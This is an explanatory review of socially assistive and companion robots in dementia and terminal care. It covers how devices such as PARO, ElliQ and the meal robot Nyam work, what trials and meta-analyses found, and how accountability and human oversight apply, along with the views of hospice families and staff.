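# Socially assistive robots in dementia and terminal care: emotional care, accountability and human oversight

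## What these robots are and who they are used with

A socially assistive robot has a body and helps people mainly through social interaction (talk, touch, movement, well-timed prompts), with little or no physical labour. Care homes, hospitals and families use them with older people, especially those with dementia, to calm them, keep them company, draw them into therapy or remind them to eat. More rarely, carers use the robots with people who are dying. Many of these patients cannot tell what the robot is, notice when it goes wrong or complain about it afterwards. Someone else has to do this for them, and it is often unclear who that should be.

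The definition goes back to Feil-Seifer and Matarić's *Defining Socially Assistive Robotics* (2005), which placed the new field where assistive robotics and socially interactive robotics overlap. Assistive robotics had mostly meant wheelchairs, manipulator arms and machines that move a patient's limbs. Socially interactive robots were built for the interaction itself. A socially assistive robot also interacts with people, but it does so to help them recover, learn or make some other progress that a therapist can measure.

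Feil-Seifer and Matarić wrote that socially assistive robots help people without physical contact. A robotic seal on someone's lap still qualifies, because stroking it is part of the social interaction, and their paper counts companion robots as assistive. A companion robot is a socially assistive robot whose main purpose is company or comfort. It fits the definition less well in another respect, because comfort is harder to measure than the recovery of a stroke patient's arm. The paper also asked why a machine that does no physical work needs a body. Feil-Seifer and Matarić answered that people attribute goals and intentions to even the simplest thing that moves, but they left open how far that improves anyone's health.

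### The working cycle

Whatever their shape, these robots repeat the same steps. They sense, estimate the person's state, choose a behaviour and act. Some then record what happened or alert a carer.

PARO, a robotic baby harp seal from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), is a simple example. Its sensors detect touch, sound, light and posture, and its software uses those signals to work out whether someone is stroking the seal, hitting it or calling its name. The review *Increasing efficiency and well-being?* (2023) mentions a basic model of emotions that lets the seal display happiness, anger or sleepiness. The seal responds by turning its head, moving its flippers, blinking and squealing.

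Developers decide much of a robot's behavior in advance, sometimes in detail. According to AIST's *PARO, the Neurological Therapeutic Medical Robot*, PARO, a robotic seal, shows no upset reaction when a person with dementia hits it, because a reaction might put that person in a critical state. It does recoil when the user has a developmental disorder.

The robot's estimate of how someone feels is the weak step, because it can only be inferred from sensor readings. UBTECH, a Chinese robot maker, told the state newspaper Global Times in August 2026 that its software recognises more than 20 emotions with over 90 per cent accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing whose faces and voices the company tested the software on. When the estimate is wrong, the robot responds to an emotion the person is not feeling, and someone with advanced dementia is unlikely to correct it.

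PARO can only move and make sounds. Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, left residents of Japanese group homes to play with the seal largely by themselves, and checked on the sessions with an audio recorder. Other robots can message a carer, or stop and call for help. This handover to a human is called escalation.

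### Four kinds of robot

Research has concentrated heavily on robots for company or social interaction. Trainum, Tunis and colleagues (2023), in *Robots in Assisted Living Facilities*, found 69 studies in residential care up to February 2022. Sixty were about robots of this kind, six were about robots that help staff with tasks, and three were about robots that let a distant person be present. PARO accounted for 22 of the studies.

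Robotic pets are the simplest companions. PARO, a robotic seal, is 57 centimetres long, weighs about two and a half kilograms and has soft white fur. It cannot crawl, and *Social robots in advanced dementia* (2015) adds that it cannot change its sounds. These are recordings of Canadian harp seals, according to the World Economic Forum's *Robots are helping to take care of Japanese senior citizens* (2018). Some press accounts wrongly describe PARO as talking, and even a research review, *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people with dementia* (2023), writes that it "speaks". Robotic cats, dogs and birds work on the same principle, and a hospital in Colorado has tried them with patients who have moderate to advanced dementia, as CBS News reported in *Robotic pet program brings joy to dementia patients at UCHealth*.

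Some talking robots are tabletop devices, and others are roughly human in shape. ElliQ, from Intuition Robotics, is a tabletop device that swivels, gives reminders about medicines and appointments, and starts conversations unprompted. Pepper, a humanoid from the Japanese company SoftBank, is an older design. The World Economic Forum reported that in 2018 care workers were still hoping for a Pepper that would take voice commands and move around independently. At the Broca hospital in Paris, a small humanoid called NAO has patients complete well-known proverbs to exercise their memory and language, according to Infobae's *Francia prueba robots e IA para acompañar a personas con alzhéimer* (2026).

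A mobile prompting robot goes to the person to give reminders. *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (ABC News, 2026) describes Stretch 4, a wheeled robot that approaches a 59-year-old man with dementia several times a day in the couple's New Hampshire flat and prompts him to exercise, eat lunch or drink water. Some people have likened the robot to a coat rack, and focus groups in memory care units told Momotaz Begum, the computer scientist whose laboratory runs the pilot, that many older adults would prefer something like a pet. She has since concluded that the robot's appearance does not matter.

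A person elsewhere talks through a telepresence robot and usually steers it, using a camera, a microphone and often a screen. Alter-Ego, a 1.2-metre robot in an Italian hospital, can stand in for a doctor working remotely, according to Digital Journal's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026). It can also fetch a bottle of water or guide a patient to treatment, and robots quite often fit more than one category in this way.

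### Scripted and generated speech

A scripted robot speaks only lines that someone wrote beforehand. The software picks the line and may also restrict the patient's reply. For example, Stretch's question about exercise ends with "Please answer yes or no." A care provider (the organisation that runs the home or service) can read the whole script before any patient hears it, and can find the exact line after a mishap. Scripted lines can also be recorded in a human voice, which stroke patients preferred in early work that Feil-Seifer and Matarić cite. But people with dementia often give answers that the script's writer did not foresee, and the script has no lines for responding to them.

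Generated speech comes from a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text that composes each reply word by word, so nobody reads a reply before the patient hears it. A robot with such a model can keep up when a resident starts talking about her childhood village, but it can also agree with her that her dead husband will be home for supper. In the Shenzhen care home that Global Times visited, a small walking robot called Wukong listens to a woman's story from her youth, then sums up her feelings and offers a few words of comfort that could not have been scripted in advance.

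The same technology works without a robot. An Agence France-Presse story, which Asharq Al-Awsat carried as *أصوات مألوفة وحيوانات أليفة... الذكاء الاصطناعي في خدمة مرضى ألزهايمر*, describes an 83-year-old in a French care home who talks on the telephone for about ten minutes with an artificial copy of her grandson's voice. She tells it several times that she has paid her taxes. The system, Livana, has no body, so it falls outside the definition, but a maker could put similar software into a robot. A maker can also combine the two methods, using a fixed script for medicines and a model for small talk.

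### Dementia, capacity and dying

Dementia is a lasting decline in memory, thinking and behaviour that interferes with daily life. More than 57 million people live with it, and Alzheimer's disease causes 60 to 70 per cent of cases, according to Alzheimer's Disease International figures reported by Libero in *In Francia robot e IA a supporto delle terapie per l'Alzheimer* (2026).

Early in dementia, a person forgets recent conversations, struggles to find words and may make odd decisions about money, but can still discuss the robot in front of her quite sensibly. Later she may not recognise the room or her daughter, and may confuse what is real with what is pretend. Agitation, meaning restless, distressed or aggressive behaviour, is common by then, and carers score it with rating scales. In the advanced stage she says few words or none, and depends on others to eat, wash and move. Carers then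 have to look for signs of pain or fear in her face, her posture and the sounds she makes. The order of symptoms varies; frontotemporal dementia, for instance, can damage judgement and behaviour while memory is still fairly good.

The people in the studies are mostly very old and mostly women. In the trial by Inoue and colleagues, the average age was about 87, and 75 of the 85 residents in the final analysis were women. Not every study of care-home robots concerns dementia. Only 27 of the 69 that Trainum and colleagues reviewed reported including people with cognitive impairment.

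Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. A woman may know whether she wants the robot seal on her lap but be unable to weigh whether a company should store recordings of her voice. She may be able to decide about the recordings in the morning but not by late afternoon, because tiredness, pain, an infection or a new drug can impair thinking for hours or days. Inoue and colleagues had family members or legal guardians sign the consent forms, asked the residents themselves where possible, and had staff confirm on the day that each resident was willing.

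Patients can still have clear preferences even when their capacity is in doubt. At the Broca hospital, Agence France-Presse watched a 99-year-old patient frown at Miroki, an orange humanoid robot with a cartoon face, and object that its hands were too long. She refused to interact with it but let the staff put PARO on her lap.

Palliative care aims to relieve suffering in serious illness, including pain, breathlessness, fear and the family's distress. It can be given at any stage and alongside other treatment. Terminal care is palliative care in the last weeks or days of life, when staff stop treatments that no longer help and focus on comfort and company. Dementia is eventually fatal, but the decline is so slow that families and doctors often struggle to say when the last phase has begun. A dying person may sleep most of the day and be unable to follow a sentence or stroke an interactive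 robot, which leaves the robot little to respond to.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility, accountability and liability differ, although people use the words almost interchangeably in everyday speech. Suppose a prompting robot reminds a resident to take a tablet that her doctor stopped the day before, and she takes it, grows dizzy and falls. The nurse whose job was to update the robot's schedule is responsible, and others can rightly blame her for how she did it. The manager of the home is accountable, and must explain the incident to the resident's daughter and the inspector and accept the consequences. The company that owns the home may be liable, which means it has a legal duty to pay for the harm even if it did nothing blameworthy. In a small home, one person might be responsible, accountable and liable.

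How much the nurse could have prevented depends on whether she was in the loop or on the loop. A human is in the loop when the robot cannot act until a person approves. For example, the reminder appears on the nurse's phone, and the robot speaks only after she has checked it against the chart. A human is on the loop when the robot acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. The staff in the trial by Inoue and colleagues were roughly on the loop. They put PARO on the table, told residents it was there, and afterwards stepped in only to help someone reach it or to stop one resident from monopolising it.

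Requiring approval before every action would make no sense for a robotic seal that has to respond to a hand on its back, but it is feasible for a reminder to take tablets. With or without this approval, the people already giving care need to be able to start, stop and configure the robot with very little extra work, as Feil-Seifer and Matarić asked in 2005.

### Where the robots are in 2026

Counts of these robots are poor, and most come from their makers. Ageless Innovation (2026), which makes the Joy for All robotic pets, claims to have passed 750,000 "adoptions" in 2025. That total does not show how many went to people with dementia or how many are still in use. The most recent count for PARO is the developer's figure of more than 6,000 in over 30 countries, given in a brochure from Japan's space agency (JAXA, 2019). Price may explain part of the difference, since a PARO cost 400,000 yen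 (about $3,800) in Japan in 2018. PARO's inventor, Takanori Shibata, wrote in 2025 that it has medical-device status in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Australia, Hong Kong and Singapore.

Sony has stopped making Aibo, its robotic dog, and the stock has sold out. The company now repairs Aibos that owners have donated and places them in hospitals and other facilities, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026). Sony does not disclose how many it sold.

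ElliQ is in thousands of American homes and averages more than 45 interactions a day, according to Intuition Robotics (2026). The device starts conversations itself, so that average partly measures its own prompting. In March 2026, Washington State began offering ElliQ through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, according to the company's announcement, *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients Stay* (2026). The offer is for adults with physical, intellectual or developmental disabilities who receive care at home, so it is not a dementia programme. Private customers pay $60 a month and a $250 enrolment fee, according to AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*.

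Most projects elsewhere are pilots. The French work is still being tested, and Livana's trial involved seven of the 29 Alzheimer's patients in its care home. The Shenzhen home has used robots since 2019 and now has several kinds, including a humanoid that leads tai chi. UBTECH claims more than 10,000 pre-orders for a line of lifelike humanoids unveiled in May, but an analyst at the market research firm IDC told Global Times that large-scale use is still developing. ABC News reported that humanoids remain far from useful in most private homes, and one that trips could injure a person who cannot get out of its way.

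## What trials found for people with dementia

Researchers have tested PARO, a robotic seal, more often than any other robot in dementia care, mostly in small trials. The largest trial included 415 residents with dementia from 28 care homes in South-East Queensland, Australia (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017, *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia*). Some got the working seal, some got the same seal with its robotic features disabled, and the rest got usual care.

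### The seal switched on and switched off

Moyle and colleagues ran a cluster-randomised trial, assigning whole homes rather than individuals because residents living together would otherwise have soon handled one another's seals. Nine homes got PARO, ten got the disabled seal and nine continued their usual care. Three afternoons a week for ten weeks, an assistant handed each resident the seal, recited a fixed introduction, left, and returned after 15 minutes to collect it. The residents averaged about 7 out of 30 on a test of cognition, which is very low. The researchers excluded people with a terminal illness or unrelenting pain.

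The researchers measured agitation in two ways. At five points in the trial, the assistants filmed each resident for half an hour, and trained coders timed how long the person looked at the seal, talked, or showed pleasure, anger or agitation. Residents were therefore not alone during the filmed sessions. Care staff also filled in a 14-item questionnaire on how often each resident had been agitated over the previous two weeks.

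The researchers reported differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores. They treated 0.2 as small, 0.6 as medium and 0.8 as large. Residents looked at the working PARO seal more than at the disabled one (0.61) and talked somewhat more (0.29). Compared with usual care, PARO increased pleasure (0.20) and reduced the agitation seen on film (0.12). If scores follow a bell curve, 0.12 means that about 55 per cent of residents with PARO were less agitated than the average resident receiving usual care. With no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

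The staff questionnaires showed no difference between any of the groups. The seal may calm people while it is on their lap but do little for the rest of the fortnight. Missing data could also explain the result, since many staff never completed the forms.

The disabled seal had the same fur and face as PARO and came with the same visit, so none of its effect can come from sensors or software. It reduced blank expressions about as much as PARO did (0.20 against 0.18). The direct comparison between the seals is the proper test of the robotics, and in it PARO did better only on attention. After ten weeks, the two seals did not differ significantly on pleasure or agitation. PARO beat usual care on both of these measures and the disabled seal did not, but this makes the robotics look more useful than they were. The trial was not precise enough to rule out a small extra calming effect from the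 robotics.

PARO's advantage over usual care in residents' pleasure also shrank, from 0.78 in the first week to 0.60 in the fifth and 0.35 in the tenth. Its advantage over the disabled seal was 0.59 in the first week and no longer significant by the fifth, although residents kept looking at the working seal more than at the disabled one throughout. Five weeks after the sessions ended, Moyle and colleagues found no remaining benefit from PARO.

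In *The cost effectiveness of using PARO, a therapeutic robotic seal* (2018), Mervin and colleagues calculated that, compared with usual care, PARO cost a care provider an extra $50.47 per resident over the trial and the disabled seal an extra $37.26. Each point of agitation averted on the staff questionnaire cost $13.01 with PARO and $12.85 with the disabled seal. They considered both good value because group activities and sensory programmes cost far more per point.

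The prices per point are unreliable, though. They match the costs divided by the raw differences in staff ratings, 3.88 points for PARO and 2.90 for the disabled seal. Those differences came from only about half of the residents and were not statistically significant. The true difference could be zero, in which case no price per point can be calculated. It is safer to conclude that the disabled seal cost less and calmed people about as well.

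### The seal against a human visitor

Comparing PARO with usual care favors the robot, because a resident who gets PARO also gets a visit. A hospital trial in Pennsylvania used a stricter comparison. Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023), in *PARO Robot Interaction Decreases Pain and Agitation Scores in Hospitalized Older Adults*, enrolled patients with dementia, delirium (sudden confusion brought on by illness) or both. They gave 45 patients two one-hour sessions with PARO, and 42 others two sessions with a research assistant.

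On the first day, PARO calmed patients more than the human visitor did. Agitation scores fell within 20 minutes from 9.3 to 3.9 in the PARO group and from 9.4 to 7.0 in the visitor group. The PARO group stayed calmer for the rest of the hour, but the difference was no longer significant. On a ten-point scale that rates pain from a patient's face, sounds and movements, the PARO group scored 1.64 and the visitor group 2.28 at 20 minutes, and 0.9 and 1.8 at 60 minutes. On the second day, the groups did not differ.

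The researchers made twelve comparisons, using two scales at three time points on each of two days, and found a difference in three. Average pain was also only about 2 at the start, which left little to relieve. Whoever scored the patients every 20 minutes could presumably see which of them had the robotic seal, which may have biased the scores.

The published abstract does not state whether an assistant stayed with the patients who had PARO. If one did, the trial compared visits with and without the robot, so its results would support bringing PARO on a visit but not using it to replace the visitor.

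### The pooled results

The meta-analysis *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* (Lu, Lan and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of three trials of robotic pets with 214 participants and found that agitation fell by 0.37 standard deviations. The estimate has changed little since, but reviewers disagree about how much to trust it.

*Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) searched for trials up to February 2024. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) searched up to April 2026 and included patients of any age. Of its 34 randomised trials, 14 involved older people with dementia or milder cognitive impairment, and some of the others involved autistic children.

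The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. For symptoms, a positive number means people with the robot did better. The last column gives Kim and Jeon's rating on GRADE, a four-step scale of confidence in the evidence, from very low to high.

| Outcome | Fan and colleagues | Kim and Jeon | Certainty (GRADE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agitation | 0.36 (0.17 to 0.56), 4 trials | 0.32 (−0.07 to 0.71), 4 trials | Very low |
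| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 0.09 (−0.16 to 0.35), 5 trials | 0.44 (0.03 to 0.84), 6 trials | Low |
| Depression | 0.20 (−0.15 to 0.54), 5 trials | 0.20 (−0.08 to 0.49), 7 trials | Very low |
| Quality of life | 0.05 (−0.30 to 0.41), 3 trials | 0.15 (−0.41 to 0.71), 5 trials | Very low |

The two estimates for agitation are almost the same, yet Fan and colleagues concluded that robots reduce agitation and Kim and Jeon did not. Their analyses had only two trials in common, the Australian one and a Norwegian one, and they calculated the intervals differently. Fan and colleagues found no sign that results differed between their trials, so they used a model that assumes the effect is the same in every trial. Kim and Jeon allowed the effect to vary between trials and applied a correction for small numbers of trials. With four trials, the correction multiplies the standard error by 3.18 instead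 of the usual 1.96. With the usual multiplier, their interval would run from about 0.08 to 0.56 and exclude zero. The stricter method is better here because a few small trials can easily produce a false positive.

Kim and Jeon found one significant benefit, for neuropsychiatric symptoms, a broad group that includes delusions, anxiety, apathy and agitation. This result is weaker than it looks because the pooled data include two agitation scales and an anxiety scale, so it partly repeats the agitation evidence. It also loses significance if any one of five of the six trials is left out. The prediction interval, the range where the true effect in a new care home would probably fall, runs from −0.42, a modest worsening, to 1.30, a very large improvement.

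In one of the six trials, Petersen and colleagues tested PARO with 61 residents of American dementia units and concluded that it reduced stress and anxiety. However, their table shows anxiety and depression scores rising more in the PARO group than in the control group, and higher scores on those scales are worse. Kim and Jeon assumed that the numbers were the size of the improvement, but noted that this was uncertain. Fan and colleagues report that anxiety fell by 1.93 points (interval 0.72 to 3.13), but they pooled only two trials for that estimate, including this one.

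*From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, a review of reviews, summarises a meta-analysis by Hsieh and colleagues whose findings differ from those above. Depression and anxiety improved, but agitation did not. The results for depression varied greatly between trials.

Robots probably calm some people with dementia a little, but a care provider may not see this effect in its own care home. Most of the pooled comparisons are with standard care, so they cannot show how much of the effect a soft toy would also have produced.

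There is much less evidence on talking robots. Neither recent meta-analysis names a robot that runs on a language model, and the newest trial that Kim and Jeon included dates from 2024. The closest trial in Fan and colleagues' list is a Japanese one in which 14 people played a word-chain game with a conversational robot for ten minutes, three times a week, while eight others did not. These reviews therefore give care homes no controlled evidence on robots like Wukong, which composes its own replies.

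### Loneliness, medication and quality of life

Companionship is the main selling point of these robots, but neither recent meta-analysis pooled results on loneliness. Loneliness is hard to measure in this group, partly because researchers usually rely on self-report questionnaires, which many people with dementia cannot answer reliably.

The main controlled evidence comes from a New Zealand trial by Robinson and colleagues, in which 17 residents spent an hour with PARO twice a week for 12 weeks while 17 others did crafts, watched films or played bingo. Lu and colleagues report that loneliness fell slightly with PARO, but only about half of the residents had cognitive impairment. *Artificial intelligence for older people receiving long-term care* (Loveys, Prina and colleagues, 2022) lists a Taiwanese study with no control group, in which 20 residents had PARO around the clock for eight weeks.

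A reduction in medication would matter more than a few points on a rating scale, because antipsychotic drugs raise the risk of death. *The benefits of and barriers to using a social robot PARO* (Hung, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the Norwegian trial, by Jøranson and colleagues, residents with PARO used significantly less psychotropic medication than the control group. Lu and colleagues also list a fall in medication in the American trial with the puzzling table. In both trials, though, the staff who gave out the drugs could see which residents had a robot, and that may have influenced them.

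The Australian trial could have helped here, since the title of its protocol includes psychotropic drug use, but the main results paper reports medication only at the start of the trial. At that point, 86 per cent of the PARO group and 69 per cent of the disabled-seal group were taking drugs on a list ranging from antipsychotics to painkillers. This imbalance would have made any later comparison hard to interpret.

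The pooled results show no reliable improvement in quality of life. The Norwegian trial found no significant overall difference, but residents with severe dementia did better with PARO. Those residents were a subgroup of a 53-person trial, so the finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it. A Spanish trial of PARO and the humanoid robot NAO found no overall benefit in its nursing home. At its day centre, quality of life was better in the control group than in the PARO group.

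### Who was in the room

A drug trial can use a dummy pill to keep patients and staff from knowing who got the real drug, but this kind of blinding is impossible with a robot seal that everyone can see and hear. Staff who believe in the robot may rate a resident as calmer, and the resident may respond to their enthusiasm. Kim and Jeon judged that none of the 34 trials had a low risk of bias, and the most persistent reason was that they could not be blinded.

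Moyle and colleagues partly avoided this problem by having each coder work on the films of only one group. This meant that one strict coder could lower a whole group's scores, but the coders agreed almost perfectly when the researchers checked, so a large error of this kind is unlikely.

When someone encourages residents to engage with a robot, any effect may come from the robot and that person together. According to Moyle and colleagues, every earlier PARO study used such a person. Those studies include the Norwegian, Spanish and New Zealand trials and the American trial by Petersen and colleagues. The Norwegian trial gave PARO to residents in groups for half an hour twice a week, and agitation was lower at follow-up. The Australian trial mostly left residents alone with PARO, and the staff questionnaires showed no change.

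The Norwegian sessions were also twice as long and held in groups, and they were not compared with a toy or a human visitor, so the helper's presence may not explain the difference in results. Only a trial of PARO with and without a helper would separate the helper's effect from PARO's. The recent Japanese trial by Inoue and colleagues also left residents largely to themselves, but it was published too late for either meta-analysis.

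For some trials, it is hard to find out who was present. The largest effect on neuropsychiatric symptoms that Kim and Jeon list (1.05) comes from a British trial in which Bradwell and colleagues put Joy for All robotic pets, which are much simpler than PARO, into care homes for four months. Fan and colleagues record that residents spent a total of 516 hours with the pets, but their table has no column for whether a carer sat with them.

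### Who responds and who is distressed

Nobody can yet predict who will respond to PARO, a robotic seal. Hung and colleagues reviewed 29 papers and found contradictory evidence on whether the severity of dementia matters. Some studies reported stronger effects in milder dementia, while others reported clear effects in severe dementia. Men responded less in several studies, though staff in an Australian study saw male residents gain the confidence to talk to others. Only one study gave a refusal rate, reporting that one person in ten refused to interact with the seal, so the true figure could be quite different.

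A minority of people get upset. Hung and colleagues found reports of anger, fear, wandering and agitation during sessions, and some staff and relatives worried about the seal's sounds and movements. Past bad experiences with animals may explain some of the fear. Pressing the robot on someone who is not interested can make agitation worse, and a resident who enjoys it one day may not want it the next. The resident may also be unable to turn it off, because the switch is hidden between the tail fins.

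In the Australian trial, the PARO group showed slightly more anger than the usual-care group in the first and fifth weeks (differences of 0.20 and 0.26). Moyle and colleagues reviewed the films and found that most of the anger came from a few residents, who became angry when PARO interrupted what they were doing, when other residents kept handling it, or when the assistant came to take it away, and not at the robot itself. They still counted the anger as a possible adverse effect. They were right to, because a care home that shares one robot among many residents will often have to interrupt people and take the robot away.

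Taking PARO away may also do harm later. Hung and colleagues cite one study in which depressive symptoms had increased several weeks after the robot was gone.

### What daily use requires

Trials rarely show how much work goes into a good session. Ohno, Zeid and colleagues studied this work in a 36-bed dementia unit in British Columbia (*Long-term care residents and staff perspectives on PARO using video-reflexive ethnography (VRE)*, 2026). In video-reflexive ethnography, researchers film ordinary practice and then watch the clips with the people who do the work. Ten residents met PARO in groups twice a week for four weeks, with a staff member and the researchers present. Ten staff members then watched five short clips and discussed whether they could use the robot on the unit.

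Seven of the ten residents regularly stroked, held or talked to the PARO seal, and the other three preferred to watch. One resident turned down her usual tea to stay with it. Much of this depended on staff, who put the seal within reach, guided residents' hands to it and talked about what it was doing. Staff expected that without this help the seal would end up "sitting in the corner of the room."

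The staff also thought that someone would have to supervise PARO constantly. Seven of the ten residents used wheelchairs, and some of them could not hold the robotic seal or fit it comfortably on their laps. Staff expected residents to try to feed PARO because they had tried to feed another robotic animal. Someone would also have to charge, store and wipe down PARO, and clean the residents' hands. Hung and colleagues report that a British hospital kept a PARO clean enough for infection control over nine months, but that its staff found the cleaning long and onerous.

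Moyle and colleagues suggested giving residents PARO when staff are busy elsewhere. Their assistants left residents alone with it for 15 minutes at a time, so this is possible for some people. But the assistants were extra staff who delivered and collected every seal, and in a care home the regular carers would have to find time to do this. The Canadian unit's manager wanted something that would free up a little staff time and doubted that a robot needing constant supervision would succeed.

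The study was small, and residents had PARO only in organised sessions, so it cannot show what routine use would look like. The unit already used dolls and robotic cats with a simulated heartbeat, so staff could compare them with PARO. They cost a couple of hundred dollars, while PARO cost about $6,000. The manager thought residents liked the dolls and cats just as much, and concluded that the unit did not need a high-functioning robot.

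## What is known about robots in terminal care

Very little of the evidence from dementia trials comes from people who are dying. Moyle and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone with a terminal illness from the largest trial of PARO, the robotic seal. Some hospices nevertheless use robotic pets. *Robotic Animal Use among Older Adults Enrolled in Palliative or Hospice Care* (Miles, Fields and colleagues, 2024) mentions a Florida hospice that accepted 100 donated robotic cats and dogs for isolated patients with dementia, and a veterans' hospital in Virginia that received ten robotic pets from the Red Cross.

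### Robotic pets in hospices

Miles and colleagues searched for studies of robotic animals with people aged 65 or over in palliative or hospice care. (American hospices care for people with a life expectancy of six months or less.) They screened 726 articles, read 58 in full and kept two. They rejected 43 of the 58 for not reporting any participants in hospice or palliative care. Some dying people may have taken part in those studies, but nobody can separate their results from everyone else's.

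One of the two remaining articles is a case report by Brecher about a 90-year-old veteran with Alzheimer's disease in an American hospice unit. He had terminal restlessness, which is agitation and often anguish near death, and he swore at staff and hit them at mealtimes. Lorazepam, a sedative, and haloperidol, an antipsychotic, had helped little. Staff gave him a Joy for All robotic cat, which purrs and moves when stroked, instead of raising the doses. Brecher reported a clear improvement within 24 hours, and the man's aggression almost disappeared as he stroked and watched the cat. He spent his last three days in bed without needing his scheduled sedative, and the cat stayed on his bed for the final 24 hours. His family were grateful that he died peacefully and with less medication.

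The cat may well have helped, but one case cannot show that it did. The man was already receiving drugs and behaviour therapy when it arrived. Dying people often become quiet and unresponsive in their last days, so he might have needed less sedation anyway. Brecher did not record how often the man had the cat or what the man thought of it.

The other article, by Birks and colleagues, is about a 127-bed Australian care home where three recreational therapists used PARO every day for about four months. The therapists, who kept journals and gave interviews, were the study's only participants. They thought PARO brought happiness and comfort to residents near the end of life, and that some withdrawn residents told it things they had kept to themselves. They also reported that some other staff found the seal infantilising or a waste of money, or suspected that it was monitoring them. Birks and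 colleagues do not say how many residents were dying. Miles and colleagues could confirm only that at least one resident was receiving palliative care.

Miles and colleagues call these findings promising and say one of the articles gives the perspective of people receiving care, but neither article contains a dying person's own account of the robot. Their call for proper trials is better justified, particularly as hospices are already using the pets.

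Five years earlier, there was even less to review, so Nwosu, Sturgeon and colleagues collected opinions for *Robotic technology for palliative and supportive care* (2019) at a public debate, a computer science seminar and a palliative care conference. They then held a round-table discussion with 15 volunteers, five of them members of the public. The opportunities they list include company for patients, care for people in remote places, staff training on manikins that can show emotion, and help with medicines, food and drink.

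Participants feared that patients would see less of their families and clinicians, that staff would lose their jobs, and that money for robots would come out of community programmes. Nwosu and colleagues also asked who would be responsible when a robot failed, and whether staff should keep using one with a patient who had lost decision-making capacity. Some of the strengths they list are hopes, such as the claim that robots can repeat a task without making errors; a robot in Barcelona later had considerable trouble with custard. They acknowledged that their method was subjective and that they could draw no conclusions about whether robots work.

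### A meal robot in a palliative care hospital

*Relational autonomy with robots* (Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà, 2026) describes Nyam, a robot that carries food from a plate to a patient's mouth on a spoon. Because Nyam gives physical help, it would not normally count as a socially assistive robot. Vallès-Peris and colleagues, who studied its social effects, nevertheless class it as one because they think those effects depend on how it fits into the relationships around a patient.

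Nine patients aged 52 to 86 took part, all with severe upper-body mobility problems. Each used the robot for a snack on five days. Some patients pressed a button to move the arm, some looked at the robot and opened their mouths, and some had a version that also spoke and showed facial expressions. The researchers relied mainly on watching one late meal with each patient, supplemented by interviews. Although the study took place in a palliative care hospital, the hospital's team excluded people with dementia or delirium and people in the last days of life, so the study did not cover terminal care.

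Nyam reliably got yogurt into patients' mouths, and nobody coughed, vomited or inhaled food. But custard ran off the spoon, so the first patients had no choice but fat-free yogurt. The engineer spent about 20 minutes, and occasionally 45, calibrating the arm before each snack. The robot then took at least ten minutes to serve half to three-quarters of a pot, and it could not scoop up the rest. Some patients were so weak that they gave up before then. The three versions made no noticeable difference to how the meals went.

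Patients therefore had less say than usual over their snack, yet they told the researchers the robot was good for their autonomy and well-being. Vallès-Peris and colleagues explain this with relational autonomy, the idea that people can only do things for themselves with the support of others. Someone who depends on carers therefore gains autonomy when those relationships work well, whereas the usual view defines autonomy as deciding and acting without interference.

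The robot brought people into the room. A roboticist, a nurse and a health assistant attended every meal, and sometimes more than seven people were present. Grandchildren came to see the robot, and a hospital director came to greet a man who usually spent the day alone. When an 86-year-old woman said she would like to go on eating with the robot "with many people", the researcher asked whether she meant other patients or the visitors, and she said the visitors. An 83-year-old man was pleased that people counted on him for something like this.

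These patients plausibly felt better, but the study cannot show how much of this was due to the robot, because it did not include patients who ate with an ordinary spoon while the same group of people gathered around them. Vallès-Peris and colleagues discuss the Hawthorne effect, in which people respond to the attention that comes with being in a study, and argue that this attention is part of what needs explaining. That makes sense for understanding the patients' experience, but it is less useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the robot, because the director and the engineer would probably stop coming once its use was routine.

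The word "autonomy" also covers both feeling cared about and having control. A man who feels that more people care about him has gained something important, but he still cannot have custard, so it would be misleading to use his answer as evidence that robots give dying patients more control. Another patient, a 74-year-old man who could not lift a spoon, said that what he valued at mealtimes was that the person feeding him was comfortable. For him, being fed was partly a way of spending time with someone, and a better robot arm would not replace that.

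### What families and hospice staff would accept

The most direct evidence on dying people with dementia comes from interviews about technology that most participants had never used in care. Oh, Parker Oliver and colleagues (2026), in *Is there a role for artificial intelligence in end-of-life care*, spoke to 30 family carers of American hospice patients with dementia and to nine hospice staff (six nurses, two bereavement counsellors and a music therapist). The interviewers described possible uses of AI, including chatbots, symptom monitoring and robots that help with daily activities, and asked participants what they thought of them. About half of the participants had never knowingly used AI.

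Many of the uses that family carers and staff welcomed were practical. Carers wanted quick answers about pain, medicines and what to expect next. They also liked the idea of a system that would track appointments and doses or notice small changes in the patient, although two wanted a human to check its judgement. One woman had filmed her partner's breathing at night to show the nurse, and thought AI might have helped her know sooner whether to worry. Staff wanted AI to help order supplies and write notes so that they could spend more time with patients, but they did not want it to take over the care itself.

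Opinions on AI companionship were divided. One carer said their father had become sillier as he lost language, which some people found awkward, but that a robot pet would not mind. Many family carers were lonely or anxious themselves, and some thought they would welcome a voice to talk to. But some carers and staff strongly opposed AI companionship for anyone, objecting that it would not be authentic human contact when such contact mattered most. One carer called it "false" and said she would reject it every time.

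Other objections were about what the technology might do. A hospice nurse feared that patients would confuse its output with reality. Another staff member described patients who insist they have to catch a train or collect the children from the school bus. A sympathetic reply could encourage them to try, so staff steer the conversation elsewhere. A carer pointed out that a conversation about something as dull as insurance can suddenly turn to grief, and doubted that AI would handle the change well.

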